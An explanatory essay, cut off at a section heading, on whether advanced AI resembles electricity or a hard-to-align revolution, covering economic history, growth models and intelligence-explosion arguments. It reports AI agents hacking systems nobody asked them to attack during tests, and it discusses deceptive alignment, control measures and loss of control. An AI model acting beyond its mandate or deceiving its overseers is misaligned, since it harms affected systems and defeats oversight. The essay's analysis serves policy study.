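# Is advanced AI like electricity, or like a revolution that is hard to align?

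## The question and the terms it uses

People who try to judge how much advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will matter usually compare it with something that has already happened. Some liken it to electricity, the automobile or the computer, which changed daily life over decades, stayed under human control, and are now found in every developed country. Others liken it to the Industrial Revolution, or to the arrival of a new species more intelligent than humans. The choice of comparison has practical consequences. Through the autumn of 2026, politicians and AI companies argued over whether a country should slow AI development for safety if a rival might then get ahead. The Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, titled a podcast on this question *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026).

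In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for AI development to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the research that produces better AI, and a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger, and that the United States could keep its lead in a coordinated slowdown. President Donald Trump disagreed. He likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" and said he wanted to stay ahead of China, according to Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Reuters. At the United Nations, he declared that "whoever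 wins 'super intelligence', wins". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, quotes this as an example of language that misdirects policy. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would give China the competitive edge, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*.

Amodei and Trump have more in common than this suggests. In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected an outright pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. The Chinese experts in Qi's article thought both American positions had the same aim, to contain China. Chinese advisers have not offered to slow down either. "Development is paramount," Gao Wen, a member of China's strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls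 to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). So the American dispute is only partly about whether it matters who builds advanced AI first, and is also about whether that AI will do what its builders want.

### Two questions, four answers

The answer depends on judgements about whether AI gives the leading country a lasting lead and whether AI is hard to align. A lasting lead is an advantage that persists or grows for decades instead of disappearing as rivals copy the technology. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers or users intend.

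| | No lasting lead | A lasting lead |
|---|---|---|
| **Not hard to align** | *Ordinary-technology view:* AI will change the world as electricity and computers did, gradually and under human control | *Safe-and-decisive view:* AI poses no serious alignment problem, and whichever country gets there first will stay ahead |
| **Hard to align** | *No established name:* many hazardous systems in many hands, and no winner | *Hard-to-align-revolution view:* AI will bring a change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution, much faster, with systems that are difficult to align |

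On the ordinary-technology view, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend, a national slowdown would add little safety and sacrifice little power, and its main drawback would be delayed benefits. On the safe-and-decisive view, the slower country gives up a decisive advantage and gets nothing in return. People who hold the hard-to-align-revolution view face the real dilemma, because they fear both a system that its makers cannot control and a rival who builds it first with less care. Amodei's proposals fit this view, since he wants the United States to hold talks with China on AI safety and to keep its export controls.

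In that last cell, a country gets a "lasting lead" only if it can control the AI it has built. If it cannot, the advantage may pass to the AI system itself, leaving no country with the lead.

No well-known school of thought holds the view in the remaining cell, that AI is hard to align and no one can keep a lasting lead, but such a world is possible. Many countries and firms would run systems of roughly equal strength, and any of these systems might act against its owner's intentions. Each advance would give an advantage only until others copied it, so being first would be worth little, while a badly aligned system anywhere could harm everybody. The Chinese experts in Chen's article come close to this view when they warn that a winner cannot escape the risks of AI. The article appeared in a Beijing state newspaper, which has an interest in telling Americans that there is no race to win.

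### Terms

*General-purpose technology* is the economists' name for the class to which electricity and the computer belong. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg coined it in work that they circulated in 1992 and published three years later. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995), in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?*, set three criteria:

- **Pervasiveness.** The technology spreads to most sectors of the economy.
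- **Continual improvement.** It keeps getting better, and so keeps lowering costs for its users.
- **Further innovation.** It makes it easier for the sectors that adopt it to invent new products and processes of their own. Electric power, for example, made the domestic refrigerator and the radio worth inventing.

*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology into use, as distinct from its invention. A general-purpose technology may take decades to diffuse because each sector has to work out how to use it.

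These criteria do not answer either question in the table. A technology can spread everywhere, keep improving and lead to many inventions whether one country stays ahead in it or all countries draw level. The criteria also have no bearing on control. Calling AI a general-purpose technology therefore does not commit someone to the ordinary-technology view, although writers often treat the first as implying the second.

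*Alignment* means making an AI system's aims match what its developers want, a problem that electrical appliances don't raise. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing down its aims line by line. The system may therefore learn to pursue something that scores well in training but departs from what they wanted elsewhere. Misuse is a separate problem, because even a perfectly aligned system can do great harm if its user wants harm.

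*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. *Recursive self-improvement* is AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. If this makes progress accelerate rapidly, the result is an *intelligence explosion*. Whether that happens depends on how fast the research gets harder. Suppose that one generation of AI takes twelve months to build, and that each generation halves the time needed for the next. The generations then take twelve months, six, three and so on, so any number of them would fit within two years. If instead each advance is harder than the last by just enough to offset the extra research power, every generation still takes twelve months and there is no explosion, even though AI is doing the research.

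A *fast takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI in days to months, rather than years or decades. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races* (2023), the essayist Scott Alexander describes Americans going to bed with China six months ahead and waking to find that it has fusion power and starships. An intelligence explosion is the most likely cause of a fast takeoff, but progress might accelerate and still take several years to reach vastly superhuman AI.

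The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses *decisive strategic advantage* to mean a lead, in technology and other areas, large enough to allow complete world domination. This is much stronger than a lasting lead. A country could stay richer and better armed than its rivals for fifty years while they kept their independence and the means to deter an attack. Politicians who talk about "winning" AI seldom say which they mean, and evidence that a country would gain a lasting lead does not show that it could dominate the world.

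### Two perspectives that can both be partly right

In *AI Governance* (2020), the political scientist Allan Dafoe drew a distinction similar to the one between the ordinary-technology and hard-to-align-revolution views, though he drew the line in a slightly different place. His *superintelligence perspective* centres on an AI agent with abilities vastly superior to those of humans. People who take this perspective worry about losing control and concentrate on the few laboratories likely to build such a system. Dafoe thinks this perspective is most illuminating if there is a fast takeoff. His *general-purpose-technology perspective*, which is closest to the views of most economists and policy analysts, treats AI as analogous to steam power, electricity or computers. On this view, even mundane AI can have large effects. It might reduce workers' share of income, make surveillance cheaper, shift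 military power or undermine nuclear stability.

Dafoe treats the general-purpose-technology and superintelligence perspectives as compatible. He argues that someone who worries mainly about superintelligence still needs the general-purpose-technology perspective to anticipate the political and economic conditions in which superintelligence would emerge. The general-purpose-technology perspective could describe the next ten years well, and the superintelligence perspective the years after that.

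Dafoe's general-purpose-technology perspective also gives reason for concern. His example is the combustion engine, which led to urban sprawl, blitzkrieg, strategic bombers and climate change. No single person or group was to blame for these, and there was no single moment when a more careful engineer could have prevented them. He calls such dangers structural risks, and he thinks people who focus on them may see as much risk overall as those who fear superintelligence, but spread over more scenarios.

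Dafoe placed an *AI ecology perspective* between the two, in which there is a diverse global population of AI systems, some like agents and others more like services or corporations, and no single system dominates. This perspective is the natural starting point for the view in the table's unnamed cell, but it does not imply that view by itself. For example, the researcher Eric Drexler, whom Dafoe cites, expects many narrow superhuman services and thinks they would be easier to build safely.

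### What an argument from analogy must do

An argument from a past case to AI has to identify the mechanism that produced the past outcome and show that AI shares it. For example, the fact that no country kept a lead in electricity is, by itself, weak evidence that none will keep a lead in AI. If electricity spread because foreign firms could buy the machines and hire the engineers faster than the pioneers could pull further ahead, the question is whether rivals can buy, hire or copy their way to good AI faster than the leader improves. They might not be able to if AI comes to do much of the research that improves AI, even if AI resembles electricity in every other respect.

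The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over this kind of reasoning in November 2008. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, Hanson (2008) held that every comparison selects some features of a thing and neglects the rest, and that the only issue is whether the selected features suit the purpose. Working out how hard a hammer hits requires its length and the mass of its head, while deciding whether it would look good on a wall requires its texture and colour, and for that second purpose a hammer may well resemble a mask. For the creation of machine minds, Hanson chose the concepts of growth economics, under which the arrivals of humans, farming and industry are relevantly similar because each was a sudden speed-up in growth.

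Yudkowsky (2008), in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, replied that grouping self-improving AI with farming and industry comes very close to assuming the conclusion. He distinguished two ways to predict that Socrates will die if he drinks hemlock. One is to observe that other humans have died of it. The other is to know what the poison does to nerves and muscles, which allows the prediction even without having seen such a death. Yudkowsky wanted the second kind of reasoning for AI. He has a point about Hanson's hammer examples, since none of them draws a new conclusion about the hammer by likening it to something else. Yet a commenter at the time identified the weakness in his reply by asking how much anyone knows about the underlying mechanics. Biochemists have studied many molecules, but nobody has studied a superintelligence, so a causal story about one can be as speculative as any analogy.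 Hanson could at least say that thousands of researchers had tested his concepts over decades on other cases of growth. Both men need to state a mechanism and give some evidence that it operates in AI.

Comparisons are also used to direct policymakers' attention, which has little to do with prediction. In *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI law, collects 55 comparisons and lists what each one draws attention to. "The new electricity" draws attention to wide use across industries and to inequality, a comparison with nuclear weapons to races between states and to proliferation, and "revolutionary technology" to effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Comparisons do influence opinion, but only to a degree. In an experiment that Maas cites, people who read of crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order measures more than people who read of it as a "virus",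 but most people in both groups supported such measures. Maas concludes that an analogy cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable to a purpose. That is reasonable for a legislator choosing a frame, but a forecast based on an analogy can be wrong, as when someone predicts from the history of electricity that rivals will catch up and they do not.

The two questions in the table also call for different comparisons. Economic history can help with the first, because many countries have gained a technological lead and then kept or lost it. It is much less useful for the second. Generators and cars have hurt many people, but they have no aims of their own, so their record is no evidence that AI will be easy to align. Evidence on that question has to come from cases in which one party acts on behalf of another, such as employees and bureaucracies, or from AI systems themselves.

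## The view that AI is like electricity, cars and computers

People who hold the ordinary-technology view base their forecast on what happens to AI after it leaves the laboratory. The fullest statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They call AI "normal" because they expect its large effects to take decades and think people can keep it under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor. They present this as a worldview and a median forecast, not a certainty.

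Five months later, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restated the core of their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that a long causal chain connects a more capable model to a change in society. Benefits and harms come at the end of the chain, when somebody uses the model, so people have many chances to intervene. Many limits on an AI system's power also lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

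### The stages between a model and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the development and spread of AI into stages. *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns methods into products. *Adoption* happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product, and *diffusion* follows as more of them do so. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an AI code editor as an example of innovation, and people making simple apps with AI as an example of early adoption.

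Narayanan and Kapoor accept that invention has been rapid, but doubt it has been as rapid as the volume of research suggests. The number of machine-learning papers doubles in less than two years, yet researchers concentrate on popular ideas. The field neglected neural networks for decades, and a single design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past ten years. This is the least important of the limits, because a dominant design can keep improving for years before anyone needs to replace it, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the rest of their argument would hold no matter how much invention sped up.

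Innovation is slower because products have to work in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving and the driving produced better data, but this took more than two decades. Unlike a chess program's losses, a car's mistakes can kill people, so developers could expand each round of driving only a little beyond the last.

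Tacit knowledge adds to the delay. Much of what employees know about their work isn't written down, so an AI product may have to learn the work separately in each industry, or even in each firm. Organisations are also reluctant to share sensitive data with AI companies. To learn things that nobody knows yet, AI will probably need experiments on people or institutions, such as drug trials or tests of economic policies. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will let developers scale these up quickly.

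For similar reasons, they distrust exam scores as a measure of progress. The language model GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, which rewards recall of legal knowledge. Preparing a legal filing is harder to test because it takes judgement and has no single correct answer. Automating this kind of work would also change the profession most.

Safety concerns slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues listed about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used statistical techniques that were decades old. Some hospitals tried a more complex tool, from the health-software company Epic, to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One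 of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had been relying on diagnoses made by doctors.

They argue that diffusion takes longest because firms have to change how they hire and organise work, and legislatures may have to change the law. They say the popularity of chatbots does not show otherwise, because many people who use chatbots do so rarely. They also expect that when a machine takes over a task, the task will become cheap and people will move to work that machines cannot yet do. On this reasoning, AI will not take over most of the economy at a single moment.

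Some of these limits are much firmer than others. Better software does not make patients respond to a drug sooner, and a regulator can refuse approval however capable the model is. Tacit knowledge and product development are weaker obstacles, because overcoming them mostly takes skilled labour. An AI agent that could watch how an office works and write the software it needs would do part of that labour. The case for slow change is therefore stronger in medicine and transport than in software.

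### Forty years of electric power

The historical evidence comes mainly from the economic historian Paul David, who wanted to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. His *Computer and Dynamo* compares the computer to the dynamo, the machine that generates electric current. Thomas Edison lit his first filament lamp in October 1879 and opened a power station on Pearl Street in New York in 1882. Invention and Technology's *Edison 'Jumbo' Engine-Driver Dynamo* describes the station as the prototype for central power generation. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to a History News Network summary of David's work.

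In steam-powered factories of the time, one large engine drove a whole production line through belts that ran at the same speed, so owners built multi-storey factories around it. Devine (1983) calculated that steam engines still supplied about 80% of the capacity for driving machinery at the turn of the century. Owners who bought electric motors often kept the building and the shafts, and used each motor to turn one section of shafting for a group of machines. This "group drive" changed the power source but left the work much as it was. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that for about three decades American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than its inputs of capital and labour.

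The gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work. Materials moved through it faster, and a manager could alter one department without stopping the others. Between 1919 and 1929, electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% to nearly 80%, and productivity grew by more than 5% a year. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries, which suggests a common cause.

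David and Wright also explain why this took so long. Owners had little reason to scrap steam-era factories that still worked. The price of electricity fell substantially only after 1914–17, as large regional power stations replaced generators in individual plants. These regional networks depended on changes in regulation. Labour also played a part. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and after 1920 industrial workers' hourly wages, relative to prices, were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. David and Wright reject a purely technological explanation of the boom.

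This history supports the claim that a better machine does little until people reorganise work around it, but gives much less support to a forecast of a forty-year delay for AI. Part of the forty years was spent building a cheap power supply, whereas AI products reach their users over the existing internet. AI does, like the dynamo, require people to redesign work. David later defended his parallel against sceptics who thought electrification and computing had little in common, and attributed the delay partly to the time needed for supporting innovations.

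The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this pattern into a model, which they call the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology has to invest in training, new processes and new business models, and national accounts mostly don't count these as output. Suppose a firm's 100 employees make goods worth 100, and the firm then moves ten of them from production to redesigning its work. Output falls to 90 and measured productivity drops by a tenth, although the ten are creating something valuable. Some years later, the redesigned firm makes goods worth 120 with the same staff. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its low point, but this exaggerates the improvement because part of the extra output is a return on the uncounted investment. On a graph, the dip and later rise look like a J.

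The J-curve explains how an important technology can spread while productivity figures stay flat. Flat figures are therefore hard to interpret, since firms could be reorganising around AI or finding little use for it. The model does not specify how long the dip in productivity lasts, but the dip would be shorter if AI did much of the reorganising.

### Power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument that AI will stay under human control. They object to ranking species on a single scale of intelligence and placing AI far above humans. They argue that what matters is power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Modern humans differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. An AI system's power likewise depends partly on where people deploy it, and Narayanan said in an interview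 that "that environment is something that we control" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025).

This leads Narayanan and Kapoor to a different remedy from the one most alignment researchers pursue. The fear is that AI becomes more capable, gains power as a result, and then escapes human control. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can stop a very capable system from gaining power, so they try to give it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that capabilities are likely to keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent a capable system from gaining dangerous power.

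They also expect that AI on its own will not be much more capable than people who use AI. Chess is an exception, because calculation speed matters so much that a human partner can do little better than follow the machine. They think few important tasks are like chess. They made the testable predictions that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

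Even if they are right, the comparison is reassuring only when the person can judge what the AI proposes. Someone who accepts every recommendation provides no control. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise this problem, and warn that people who must approve every decision become a rubber stamp. They prefer measures that fall between trusting the system and checking everything it does:

- **Auditing and monitoring.** Inspectors test a system before and during its use, and a person steps in when it departs from expected behaviour.
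- **Limited permissions.** The system gets access only to the data and tools that its task requires.
- **Fail-safes.** An automatic mechanism halts the system when it crosses a safety threshold, much as stock exchanges now halt trading in a sudden crash.
- **Reversible actions.** Designers make sure that people can undo what the system has done.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls mostly out of self-interest, with regulators filling the gaps. They cite self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture, became the leader in safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber sold its self-driving unit after safety failures. Market incentives worked less well in social media, where harms are hard to trace to a particular product, so companies faced weaker consequences and regulators acted slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor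 expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others social media, so their optimism about market incentives depends on harms being easy to trace.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI takes an order to make paperclips so literally that it seizes the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system control of anything important. They argue that a robot that stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly would fail at its first errand, and its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

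That reply deals well with a system that shows its faults early, but not with one that behaves well in tests and badly once it has more power, a possibility researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem. They argue that defenders can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deceit, and that protections outside the model, such as secure infrastructure, still work if detection fails. Their case therefore depends on whether detection and outside protections improve as fast as the ability to deceive, and only evidence about AI models can show whether they do.

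Their policy advice follows from the same reasoning. A model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the context to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so they would rather improve email filters than rely on the model to refuse. They also oppose restricting powerful AI to a few companies or countries, including through export controls. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and that the cost keeps falling. This is also their main reason for doubting that one country will keep its lead. They do expect countries to differ in their ability to put AI to use, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding considers a major source of national power.

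### AI as a social technology

Henry Farrell, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, describes AI as a social technology, comparing it with markets and bureaucracies instead of machines (Sahay, 2026, *Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)*). A market condenses what millions of people know and want into prices, and a bureaucracy condenses their lives into categories. Prices and categories lose information, as a compressed photograph does, but they let a society act on knowledge that no individual has. In Farrell's view, AI creates the same kind of condensed representation.

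The comparison with markets and bureaucracies is closer to the alignment problem than the dynamo is, because both produce results that nobody intended. It is not especially comforting, since societies have lived with both for centuries and have only partly controlled them. Farrell has also written, with Abraham Newman, about how states use centralised networks as weapons, as the United States has done with the SWIFT system for bank payments. A country that controlled a similar bottleneck in AI could put pressure on others even if AI proved to be an ordinary technology.

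### Two things the forecast leaves out

Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. They compare AI with nuclear power, where accidents mainly harm the careless country, and so see no strong pressure on governments to race at the expense of safety. They accept that this reasoning does not extend to weapons. Excluding military AI matters for any argument about national advantage, because a government could accept everything they say about hospitals and offices and still want to lead in AI for military reasons.

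They also decline to forecast beyond the world they describe, in which AI is far more advanced than in 2025 and much human work consists of supervising it. They point out that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial society but could not have predicted computers. This limit is reasonable if progress is gradual. But they set it partly because they reject a fast takeoff, which is one of the main points in dispute. If they are wrong, the period they leave out could arrive before the slow changes they describe are complete.

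### The view in 2026

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) made the condition explicit, calling the framework correct and useful "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. This is more guarded than the 2025 restatement, which applied the framework even to AI that improves itself. He still thought no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also called AI transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. His view and the hard-to-align-revolution view therefore no longer clearly differ on the size of the change, but they do differ on its speed and on whether people can keep control.

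In September, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had hacked another company, Kapoor and Narayanan published *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), which lists what they had got wrong. They wrote that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI might improve in areas such as cybersecurity. The first error affects the core of their argument, that harm arises when AI is deployed, because an agent that breaks out during a test can do damage before any customer or regulator has examined it.

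Kapoor and Narayanan thought other parts of their view had held up. The agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, which fits the expectation of gradual change. Kapoor and Narayanan remain cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capabilities if companies and governments invest enough, and they think extra money would do more good spent on control than on alignment research.

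The argument reached a wide audience in October through The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), a New York Times podcast episode with Narayanan. The episode's description presents a choice between seeing AI as an "alien mind" or new species and seeing it as a technology similar enough to earlier ones that people have a road map for dealing with it.

A month later Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation, STABL, to study what slows AI's effects. They position themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. The first group might say that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and the second that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials will still take years, but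 ask how to make them faster. The 2025 essay had treated such delays mainly as reasons to expect slow change. STABL will also look for ways to shorten them, and the more it succeeds, the less useful past delays will be for predicting future ones.

They now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to test for it. Most existing tests use tasks whose results are easy to check, where AI has advanced rapidly. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with better models, and the results could undermine this part of their view within a few years. Even then, they could still argue that clinical trials and slow institutions limit AI's wider effects.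 Those limits are weakest in AI research, which doesn't require clinical trials and can take place largely inside the companies that build the models.

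## The view that AI is a revolution that is hard to align

People who see AI as a revolution that is hard to align expect it to take over most intellectual work, including AI research. They think the last changes of that size were the spread of farming and the Industrial Revolution. They also expect AI systems to act on aims that developers can shape only indirectly. If this view is right, people will go through the largest and fastest change in their history while sharing the world with capable systems whose aims may differ from theirs.

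This view combines two claims, that AI will transform the world and that it will be hard to align. Either could be true without the other. The Industrial Revolution was an enormous change, but its machines had no aims. AI could likewise multiply the world's output while doing exactly what its owners ask. A system can also be hard to align and change very little. The AI agents that hacked another company during OpenAI's tests in 2026 did so without being asked, and economic growth continued as before. Even Yudkowsky, who is among the people most worried about AI, separates the two claims. He wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that a sudden leap to vast machine intelligence would be neither good nor bad in itself, because the outcome depends on the machine's goals. The two claims therefore need separate evidence, such as growth figures for the first and the behavior of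 AI agents for the second.

### Farming, industry and the size of the change

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, accepts comparisons of AI with both electricity and industrialisation. In *The impact of artificial intelligence* (2023), a chapter of the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, he argues that AI is beginning to emerge as a general-purpose technology. Such technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics, but gradually and unevenly, which is close to the ordinary-technology view. But he also argues that if AI ultimately supplants human labour in most domains, its closest analogues will be the Industrial Revolution and the Neolithic Revolution, in which people took up farming. Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone make a similar distinction in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), pointing out that electricity and the combustion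 engine did not change civilisation in the way that agriculture did.

The condition matters because electric factories still needed workers, and it takes about twenty years to raise and educate one. If computers could do the work, the workforce could grow as fast as industry could build computers. Garfinkel's argument doesn't show that AI will replace most labour, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to tasks that machines cannot yet do.

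Robin Hanson tried to estimate how large a further speed-up might be. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world output over two million years and described them as a few long periods of exponential growth, each with its own doubling time. For comparison he added the earlier growth of animal brains, although this is not economic output. His preferred model gives these figures:

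| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 145 times |

Hanson then considered another jump of the same kind. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by the three past speed-ups gives new doubling times of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. In his example, which uses the slowest of these, the new mode would first noticeably affect growth in 2041, and by 2047 output would have grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson conceded that this sounds fantastic, but thought that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have sounded just as fantastic.

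The close agreement between the three speed-ups, which suggests a law of growth, depends on the curve that Hanson chose. He also fitted a simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, which matched the data almost as closely (an average error of 1.8%, against 1.7%). Under that model, the next doubling time could be from about eighteen days to four years. Four years would mean growth of about 19% a year, which is extraordinary but still recognisable as an economic boom.

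Hanson's dates are even less reliable. His preferred model puts the next transition in 1976 or 1996 if the industrial mode lasts through as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did. Other ways of counting give 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120. Hanson also tested the models on data up to 1900. Output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century, while his preferred model predicted 22-fold growth and the simpler model predicted 35-fold.

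Growth in the years since has not matched the preferred model. In that model, the industrial mode overtakes the older one in 2020, when the growth rate should be the average of the two modes' rates. The economy should then be doubling about every twelve or thirteen years and still speeding up. Growth has instead slowed. According to Paul Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth*, world output took 15 years to double in the period ending in 1975, 20 years in the next, and more than 20 after that.

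Most figures for growth before modern times are also extremely unreliable, according to Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). One influential series for 10,000 to 400 BC is based on a single speculative paragraph, and Hanson's farming figures draw on the same population estimates. Garfinkel concluded that people have less reason to expect another explosion in growth than they had supposed.

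A well-known forecast also shows the risk of projecting such curves. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to two thousand years of population figures and forecast that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were apparently joking, as David Roodman explains in a report for Open Philanthropy. The annual growth rate of world population peaked in 1968 and has since fallen by about half.

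Two economic transitions, or three if brains are included, show that growth can speed up more than a hundredfold, but they are far too few to predict when it will happen again or by how much. In another version of the paper, Hanson says only that the past "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. Roodman writes in a comment on Garfinkel's post that he has seen no simple theory of why growth should come in jumps. Without such a theory, the case for another jump has to rest on a specific cause, such as machines that replace human labour, and the two earlier jumps are no evidence that AI will provide it.

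Even if a change will be large, people may not be able to do much about it. Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, imagines an Englishman in 1780 who wants industrialisation to go well for people today. It is hard to say what he could usefully have done. People who want to slow AI down therefore need a reason to think that decisions made now will have a lasting effect, and they have one if AI is hard to align.

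### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Hanson's growth modes describe whole economies. The classic argument that AI itself could improve very fast comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned as follows:

1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity.
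2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine could therefore design a better machine than people can.
4. Better machines would design better machines in turn, in an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make.

Good's last step holds only if the machine is "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge included this condition when he quoted the passage in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*. Many others leave it out, as Yudkowsky surprisingly did in 2013. Meeting this condition is the alignment problem, and Good's argument gives no reason to expect that the machine will meet it.

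The fourth step is the doubtful one. If the first machine is the best that people can build, and it is a better designer than they are, it can probably improve on itself. But the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first redesign raises the machine's ability by 10 points, the second by 5, the third by 2.5 and so on. The total gain will never exceed 20 points, however many redesigns follow. An explosion requires each gain to make the next one at least as large or much quicker. One version of this assumption, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

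Yudkowsky uses the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942, to explain how much depends on this. A chain reaction dies out if each neutron produces fewer than one new neutron on average. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for people to shut the reaction down. The doubling was that slow only because a few of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the same average would have made the level double every tenth of a second.

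AI research has delays too. An AI system might rewrite its own software quickly, but faster chips may need new factories. Nobody can yet calculate in advance when AI self-improvement would sustain itself, as Fermi could for his nuclear reaction. Yudkowsky thinks a very fast intelligence explosion is possible because farming and science never allowed humans to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself.

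Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. He also thought its designers would have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, but developers have since made great progress by training large models without much of that understanding. The missed date does not refute Good's argument, but it is a reason not to infer when something will happen from the fact that it is logically possible.

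Tamay Besiroglu, who used to run the research group Epoch AI, made a broader objection in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*. He likened talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Mechanical power did increase enormously, but so did trade, capital and scientific knowledge. By the same reasoning, abundant machine intelligence might not change the world until much else had changed too. This is a good objection to the idea that a single clever machine makes all further human invention unnecessary, but a weaker one to the idea of rapid progress within AI research, which needs fewer changes elsewhere.

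### The comparison with a new species

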